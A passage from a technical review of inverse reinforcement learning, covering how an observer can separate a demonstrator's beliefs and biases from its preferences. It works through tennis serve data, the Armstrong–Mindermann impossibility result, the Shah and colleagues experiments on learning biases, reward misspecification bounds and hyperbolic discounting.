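Herman and colleagues compared their method, which estimates the rewards and transition law jointly, with the relative entropy method and with one that estimates the transition law first and the rewards afterwards. Joint estimation predicted the expert's behaviour significantly better with more than three demonstrations, and it gave a more accurate transition law. It also predicted better when they applied the estimated rewards and transition law to a second satellite image, and the difference was significant with more than twelve demonstrations. They didn't test whether the resulting policy beat the expert's, but they suggest that comparing the expert's beliefs with the real transition law might make it possible to improve on it.

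However, the test assumed that the expert's beliefs were correct, so $\theta_A$ and $\theta_T$ were the same. Under this assumption, which is rational expectations again, the observer can use both the choices and the recorded transitions to estimate the same parameters. If the beliefs can differ from the real law, the transitions no longer reveal them, and the observer has to infer both beliefs and rewards from the choices alone. In the lander example, the observer then learns only that $q+c=1.15$.

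Reddy and colleagues tried a version of joint estimation on their users with mixed-up buttons, without restricting what the users might believe. It did better than random but much worse than first estimating the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes why joint estimation is difficult. Fitting the demonstrations raises the estimated reward of the expert's actions, but it also makes the estimated beliefs more optimistic about where those actions lead. Without further restrictions, the observer can't tell a high reward from false optimism.

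### Tennis serves and the chance of winning

An observer of professional tennis has a good idea of what the players want and can therefore try to infer what they believe. In a service game, one player serves every point, and the first player to win at least four points with a lead of two wins the game. The server can aim to the receiver's left or right or at the body, and gets a second serve if the first one misses. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) assume that winning the service game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0.

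They downloaded point-by-point records of 3,587 matches between 1970 and 2018 from the volunteer-run Match Charting Project. The records include 548,302 serve directions. For individual pairs of players, they estimated how often the server chose each direction, how often the serve landed in, and how often the server then won the rally. The last two probabilities form the transition law. They can depend on the side of the court, on whether it is a first or second serve, and on whether the server repeats the direction of the previous first serve to that side. The researchers call the effect of earlier serves "muscle memory".

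With this transition law, they could calculate the best direction for every situation by working backwards from the end of the game. The table shows the server's estimated chance of winning a service game on a hard court.

| Server and receiver | Actual serving | Best plan for each point | Best plan for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 82.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Nadal to Federer | 80.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
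| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Djokovic to Federer | 78.1% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Djokovic to Murray | 79.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 86.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 85.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The best plan adds between 6 and 20 percentage points to the server's chance of winning a game. The gains are this large because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to 62.3%. Across 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, the chance of winning a game rose by an average of 26% relative to its original value.

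### False beliefs or poor planning

The two columns for the best plans are almost the same, so servers lose very little by thinking only about the current point. To find out what else might be wrong, Anderson and colleagues estimated the beliefs that would make the actual serves the best choice. They allowed for some random variation in the choices but found very little. With so little randomness, a server who often varies the direction must believe that all directions are about equally good, so the estimated beliefs make the directions look more equal than they are.

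If the model assumes that the server plans for the whole game, the estimated beliefs also tend to be too pessimistic. The beliefs that explain Nadal's serving to Federer imply that he would win 64% of his service games, but he won 79%. This version of the model fitted best for only one of the ten pairs. A model of a server who plans for the current point fitted best for four pairs, and a model of one who considers only the current serve fitted best for three. For the other two, a purely statistical description fitted better than any of these models. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is false beliefs, not an inability to plan.

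The gains may be overestimated. The model of outcomes has 32 parameters, typically estimated from only 100 to 200 service games per pair. Some serve directions will by chance look better than they are, and the calculated plan will favour them. The researchers checked this by scoring the plan under 500 random variations of the estimated probabilities, and it still did much better than the actual serving. But they centred the variations on the estimates the plan was designed for, so the check doesn't remove the bias. Testing the plan on matches left out of the estimation would be more convincing.

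The results also depend on whether the model includes muscle memory. Earlier studies, including an influential one by Walker and Wooders in 2001, found that serves to the left and right win points equally often. We would expect this if servers choose well, because a server should use a better direction more often until receivers adjust to it. Anderson and colleagues find unequal chances of winning a point for nine of the ten pairs when they include muscle memory, but for only two when they leave it out. The records clearly show that earlier serves affect where most players aim, but for eight pairs there is no significant evidence that earlier serves affect the outcome. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers may cancel the effect by changing their position.

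Receivers would also adapt to a new plan. Djokovic's best plan against Nadal generally sends every first serve to Nadal's backhand, and Nadal would soon notice. Anderson and colleagues therefore don't advise players to adopt these plans. They also calculated less predictable ones, which gave smaller but still significant predicted gains. Only a trial in real matches could show how much of the gain would last.

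Finally, servers may care about more than winning the current game. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) finds that top players are efficient at winning games without wasting points, which in theory involves trying less hard on points when they are far behind. If some serves are more tiring than others, using a model that counts only wins could make a wish to save energy look like a false belief about those serves.

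### What separates beliefs from preferences

To separate beliefs from preferences, these studies assumed that the agent's beliefs are correct, used known rewards for some tasks, or used a known reward function for the agent. They all assumed that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs.

An observer who can change the stakes can use this to distinguish the two pilots. Suppose a bonus doubles the value of a safe landing to the pilot, while the fuel is still worth the same. The overconfident pilot now values a late burn at 1.9 and an early one at 1.8, and burns late 73% of the time. A pilot with correct beliefs who values the fuel at 0.65 would value a late burn at 1 and an early one at 1.35, and burn late only 3% of the time. Without the bonus, the two behave identically. The bonus separates them because it doubles the effect of a misjudged success rate but not the effect of the fuel's value.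 For this to work, the observer has to know that the bonus doubles the value of a landing to the pilot.

It can also help to ask people what they believe, as Kempton did about thermostats. This is harder with skills such as landing a spacecraft, which people may not be able to put into words.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's beliefs stay the same while the observer watches. Anderson and colleagues tested a similar assumption by comparing serves from different years. They found no significant change in the outcome probabilities when they allowed for muscle memory, but most players' choices of serve direction changed. Players may have been learning, experimenting, or switching between equally good strategies.

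Learning can look like a change in preferences. Suppose the lander pilot starts as confident as somebody who has seen 19 successes in 20 late burns. After ten real late burns with five successes, the pilot's estimate of the chance of success falls to 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the pilot burns late half the time. After 30 real late burns with 15 successes, the estimate is 68% and the pilot burns late 23% of the time. An observer who assumes the pilot's beliefs are always correct would infer that the value of the fuel fell from 0.65 to 0.50 and then to 0.38, although it was 0.2 the whole time.

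The inferred value gets closer to the truth as the pilot learns, so later records are more reliable if the observer assumes rational expectations. An observer who knows what the pilot has seen, and how the pilot learns from it, can use the earlier records too. Rawat and Rust note that a model of a learning agent has to include the agent's current beliefs in the state. A learning agent may also try an action just to find out what it does, and an observer could mistake this for a preference for that action.

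Experience may not correct an overly pessimistic belief, because a pilot who thinks late burns nearly always fail will rarely try one.

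## Opposite preferences, same behaviour: why a model of mistakes must be assumed

The studies of lander pilots and tennis players allowed for false beliefs but assumed that people act sensibly on what they believe. Without some such assumption, an observer can't infer anything about preferences from behaviour, even with unlimited data. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this and argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

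### Five tenants with the same log

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

Suppose four evenings in five are cold, and a tenant turns the heating on every cold evening and leaves it off every mild one. The outcome the tenant wants is worth 1 and the opposite outcome −1. At least five kinds of tenant would behave this way.

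| Tenant | Wants | Way of choosing | Best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | heating on cold evenings only | always picks the best action | heats on cold evenings only |
| Contrary | heating on mild evenings only | always picks the worst action | heats on mild evenings only |
| Forgetful | heating every evening | picks the best action on cold evenings, forgets the heating on mild ones | always heats |
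| Habitual | no heating at all | picks the best action on mild evenings, heats out of habit on cold ones | never heats |
| Indifferent | nothing | follows a fixed rule | any |

The contrary tenant's rewards are the competent tenant's with the signs reversed. Each of the four available fixed controllers is the best one for some tenant consistent with the log.

In general, any reward function is compatible with any observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the observer picks, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. In the example, the largest loss is 2 per evening, and any fixed controller could lose all of it. An observer who tosses a coin every evening limits the loss to 1 on average, which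 is the best possible guarantee.

This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which doesn't affect the choice of policy for the same task. Watching the person in more environments can also reduce that ambiguity, and Rawat and Rust report that varied environments can guarantee that a reward function transfers even if the data don't fully identify it. But more environments wouldn't help distinguish the contrary tenant from the competent one, because the two would behave the same way in every flat and climate.

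### Whether simplicity picks out the right tenant

The contrary tenant seems far-fetched, so it is natural to reply that the observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A program for any compatible explanation therefore needs only a few more instructions to become a program for the policy.
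2. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become a degenerate explanation. One is a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything. Another is a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A third minimises immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the person does.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible explanation.
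4. An explanation that people would accept as reasonable is much longer.

The first three steps are sound if the programming language can express these operations briefly. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the reasonable explanation.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a reasonable explanation needs. In experiments on anchoring, for example, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each such bias is in every situation, and also what counts as a bias, which people disagree about.

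The argument depends heavily on this step. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour stores the person's goals and way of planning. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they need extra instructions to repackage the behaviour. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage would favour the reasonable explanation by about 1,000 to 1. People could work this way, since they do pursue goals. But the shortest program might instead mix goals with habits in a way that doesn't match anyone's idea of what the person wants.

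Simplicity helps even less in telling the competent tenant from the contrary one. Their explanations differ by two minus signs, so the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that penalising long computing times doesn't remove the problem either.

### Stated assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The observers in the earlier cases also made such assumptions when they relied on softmax choice, rankings or declared limits on a demonstrator's loss.

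Suppose the observer assumes that the tenant gets the preferred outcome on at least 75% of evenings. That rules out the contrary tenant, who never gets it, and the habitual tenant, who gets it on 20% of evenings. The competent tenant (100%) and the forgetful one (80%) remain. A controller that always heats would help the forgetful tenant on one evening in five and annoy the competent tenant just as often. If the observer raises the threshold to 90%, only the competent tenant remains, whose policy can't be improved. A stricter assumption about competence narrows down the tenant's possible preferences by ruling out the mistakes the observer hoped to correct.

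The observer could also ask whether the tenant would like heating on mild evenings, but would then have to assume that the answer reflects what the tenant wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adds that people's comparisons between options are also compatible with several reward functions.

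For these reasons, answers shouldn't be treated as infallible, but they can still be useful. If the forgetful and competent tenants seem equally likely and answers are right nine times out of ten, a single answer raises the probability of one of them to 90%, which no amount of further logging could do.

Looking at how the person reaches a decision may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will because he seems confident. These two reward functions are opposites. An observer who could see whether Alice's decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which one she has. To see this in a human brain, though, the observer would first have to know what the brain's internal signals represent.

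### Learning the biases from data

It is risky to assume a planner, so the observer could try to learn it instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The observer trains the network to plan as the demonstrator does, then uses it to find the rewards that best explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

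The impossibility theorem still applies, so Shah and colleagues had to assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the observer also knew the rewards in some tasks, as in the lander study. In the other, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted its planning and the estimated rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

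The tests used random 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Six simulated demonstrators were used: an optimal one, one that saw only nearby rewards, two that were too impatient, one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one that was underconfident. Each also had a variant that made random errors. The observer got 8,000 demonstrations, with known rewards for 7,000 of them in the first version. The table shows the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner obtained using the estimated rewards, averaged over the demonstrators.

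| Observer's model of the demonstrator | Without random errors | With random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed to choose by softmax | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned, without that starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assumed, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

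Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but only with the additional information. When training did not start from an optimal planner, the estimated rewards were nearly worthless, even though this version best predicted what the demonstrators would do in new mazes. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the worst reward function. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% when training started from an optimal planner.

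Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. That is true when the demonstrators make no random errors, where exact planning reached 96% of the best possible reward. When they do make random errors, exact planning did much worse than learning the biases, probably because it assumed too little noise. The scores also don't show whether the new policies beat the demonstrators, because they are relative to the best possible reward rather than to what the demonstrators earned.

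A compromise is to specify the kind of bias and estimate its details from data, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does for attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes instead that the demonstrator is still learning, a weaker assumption than noisy optimality.

A bias that the observer understands can even be informative. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a person near a hole with a reward on each side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth. An over-optimistic person goes for the larger reward despite the risk of falling in, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

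### Wrong noise models that still give the right policy

Every noise model is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when an observer with unlimited data will, despite such errors, estimate a reward function that has the same best policies as the true one, and when the estimate will rank all policies in the same order.

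An observer who assumes optimality cannot treat any of the demonstrator's actions as mistakes. As with the fallible traveller, the observer has to conclude that all the actions the demonstrator takes in a state are equally good, even those it takes rarely.

Softmax with the best policy's values in the exponent works for a much wider range of mistakes. It identifies the best policy whatever the pattern of mistakes, as long as the demonstrator in each state takes every action with nonzero probability and the best action most often.

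For example, suppose three settings are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the tenant picks the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax with $\beta=1$ infers that each of the others is worth $\ln 18=2.89$ less than the best. The controller still picks the best setting. But if that setting becomes unavailable, the observer will think the other two are equally good, although one is worth 9 more. The softmax model ranks all policies correctly even if $\beta$ is wrong, but not if anything else about the model is wrong. Similarly, the maximum-entropy model can have the wrong weight on the entropy bonus and still rank them correctly.

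The condition on the most frequent action fails for the traveller who foresaw slips and therefore favoured the direct train. This failure is why the wrong softmax model led to a worse plan for the same trip.

Assuming the wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also points out. This is harmless until the observer combines the estimate with something measured in fixed units. Suppose a tenant with $\beta=1$ picks 22° over 18° on 73% of evenings, so 22° is worth 1 more to them. An observer who assumes $\beta=2$ infers a difference of 0.5. If a new tariff makes 22° cost 0.6 more than 18°, 22° is still better by 0.4, but the observer calculates that it is worse by 0.1 and switches the tenant to 18°.

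Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition law. The proof compares the true and estimated reward functions under the same discount factor and transition law. An observer who uses the same wrong assumption to estimate the rewards and to plan may still get the right policy. Under this section's softmax model, that observer's best plan is always to take the demonstrator's most frequent action, so the errors cancel. They do harm when the observer corrects the assumption but keeps the old rewards, as in the hopping-robot example, or uses the rewards for another task. If the demonstrator foresees slips, the errors may not cancel even in the same task, because finding a better policy means looking further ahead than the demonstrator's most frequent action.

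### When a small error in the model matters

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how wrong the estimated rewards can be, using the same 0-to-1 distance as in their theorem on changed environments. It proves that under softmax, or any other noise model that varies continuously with the rewards, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

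This can happen when the demonstrator chooses almost at random. Suppose 20° is worth 1 more than 25° to a tenant with $\beta=0.001$, who would therefore pick 20° on 50.025% of evenings. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.975%, the observer infers the opposite preference. A controller that always picks 25° then loses 1 per evening, while the tenant loses only about 0.5. Even without the habit, the observer would need about 16 million evenings to distinguish 50.025% from 50% by two standard errors. But if a tenant would otherwise pick 20° on 73% of evenings, a habit would have to lower that figure by 23 percentage points to reverse the inferred preference.

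*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a negative and a positive result. The negative result is for actions on a continuous scale. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ describes whether they like low numbers ($\theta$ near 0) or high ones ($\theta$ near 1). The log contains a single choice, 1, so an observer who assumes softmax infers that $\theta$ is near 1.

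But the person might in fact like low numbers and have an irrational fondness for a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, they hardly ever pick a number from it, so their overall behaviour is almost exactly softmax. Hong and colleagues show that an error like this is possible for any log, but they consider it unlikely because the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions. The log would also have to consist of choices the person almost never makes.

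Their positive result limits the error if the logarithm of each action's probability is sufficiently curved as a function of the reward parameters. Let $c$ be the minimum curvature, $\theta^{*}$ the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate. Then, on average,

$$\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the relative entropy between the demonstrator's actual choices and the model's predictions for the true rewards. With a long log, the reason is simple. The true parameters fit the choices worse than a perfect model would, by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ per step. The estimate fits at least as well as the true parameters do, but no better than a perfect model. Because of the curvature, moving a distance $x$ away from the best-fitting parameters worsens the fit by at least $cx^2/2$. The true parameters therefore can't be further away than the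 bound allows.

For example, suppose 20° is worth 0.5 more than 25° to a tenant, and a habit affects the tenant's choices as much as another 0.3 would. The tenant picks 20° on 69% of evenings, but softmax with $\beta=1$ and the true difference of 0.5 predicts 62%. The relative entropy between these two distributions is 0.010. If the observer knows that the true difference is between 0 and 1, $c$ is 0.197 and the squared error is at most 0.10. The observer infers a difference of 0.8, so the actual squared error is 0.09.

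The bound also holds for the nearly random tenant, but $c$ is then only about 0.00000025, so the bound allows the squared error of 4 that occurs when the observer infers −1 instead of 1. Hong and colleagues' positive result is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative one. Small errors in the model are fairly harmless when the demonstrator's choices respond strongly to the rewards, but dangerous when the choices hardly respond.

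The curvature condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid where moving up is best only if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6. Seeing somebody move up then supports both low and high values of the parameter. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann.

Hong and colleagues tested how error in the model of a demonstrator affects error in the estimated rewards. They used small grids and Lunar Lander, with simulated demonstrators who underestimated the role of chance, were short-sighted, had false beliefs about the craft's physics or were still learning. The error in the rewards grew no faster than the error in the model. They also collected flights from ten people, trained a policy to copy them, and used models of that policy to infer where the landing pad was.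 The estimates improved steadily as the models became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the task had only one unknown number, and the most accurate model was the copied policy itself, whereas observers of real people have no such model to work towards.

### Preferences that change with delay

Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. People often behave more as if they discounted hyperbolically, giving a reward after $t$ steps a weight of $1/(1+kt)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). Going home gives a reward of 0 at any point.

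With $k=1$, the full plan is worth $-1-\tfrac{16}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=1$ at the start, so joining and exercising looks better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16+\tfrac{30}{2}=-1$, and going home looks better. A resolute person sticks to the original plan. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

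An observer who assumes exponential discounting and optimal choice will misread the naive person. If that person buys a membership and goes straight home, the observer will infer that buying it was worth at least 0 to them. An app that acted on this inference would recommend more memberships. If the observer instead sees the sophisticated person, knows the costs and assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the observer will infer that the benefits of exercise are worth at most 19.

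Even with the right model, it is unclear what counts as an improvement. Making the naive person exercise gains 2 by the standards they had at the start but loses 1 by the standards they have at the gym. The observer must choose one of these standards or replace both with consistent discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the full plan is worth $-1-14.4+24.3=8.9$, so the person should exercise.

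But Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards needed for this last calculation are generally ambiguous, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and makes mistakes. Suppose exercising and going home from the gym are each worth 30 less than before, and buying the membership is worth 15 more. A delay of one step halves a reward for this person, so the changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. For a planner with a discount factor of 0.9, however, the full plan is now worth $14-41.4+24.3=-3.1$, so the best choice is to go home at once.

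This ambiguity matters to an observer who regards impatience as a mistake and wants to correct it, even for the same task, though it doesn't affect predictions of what the person will do in the same situation. Knowing an anchor value, such as 0 for going home from the gym, would resolve the ambiguity in this example.
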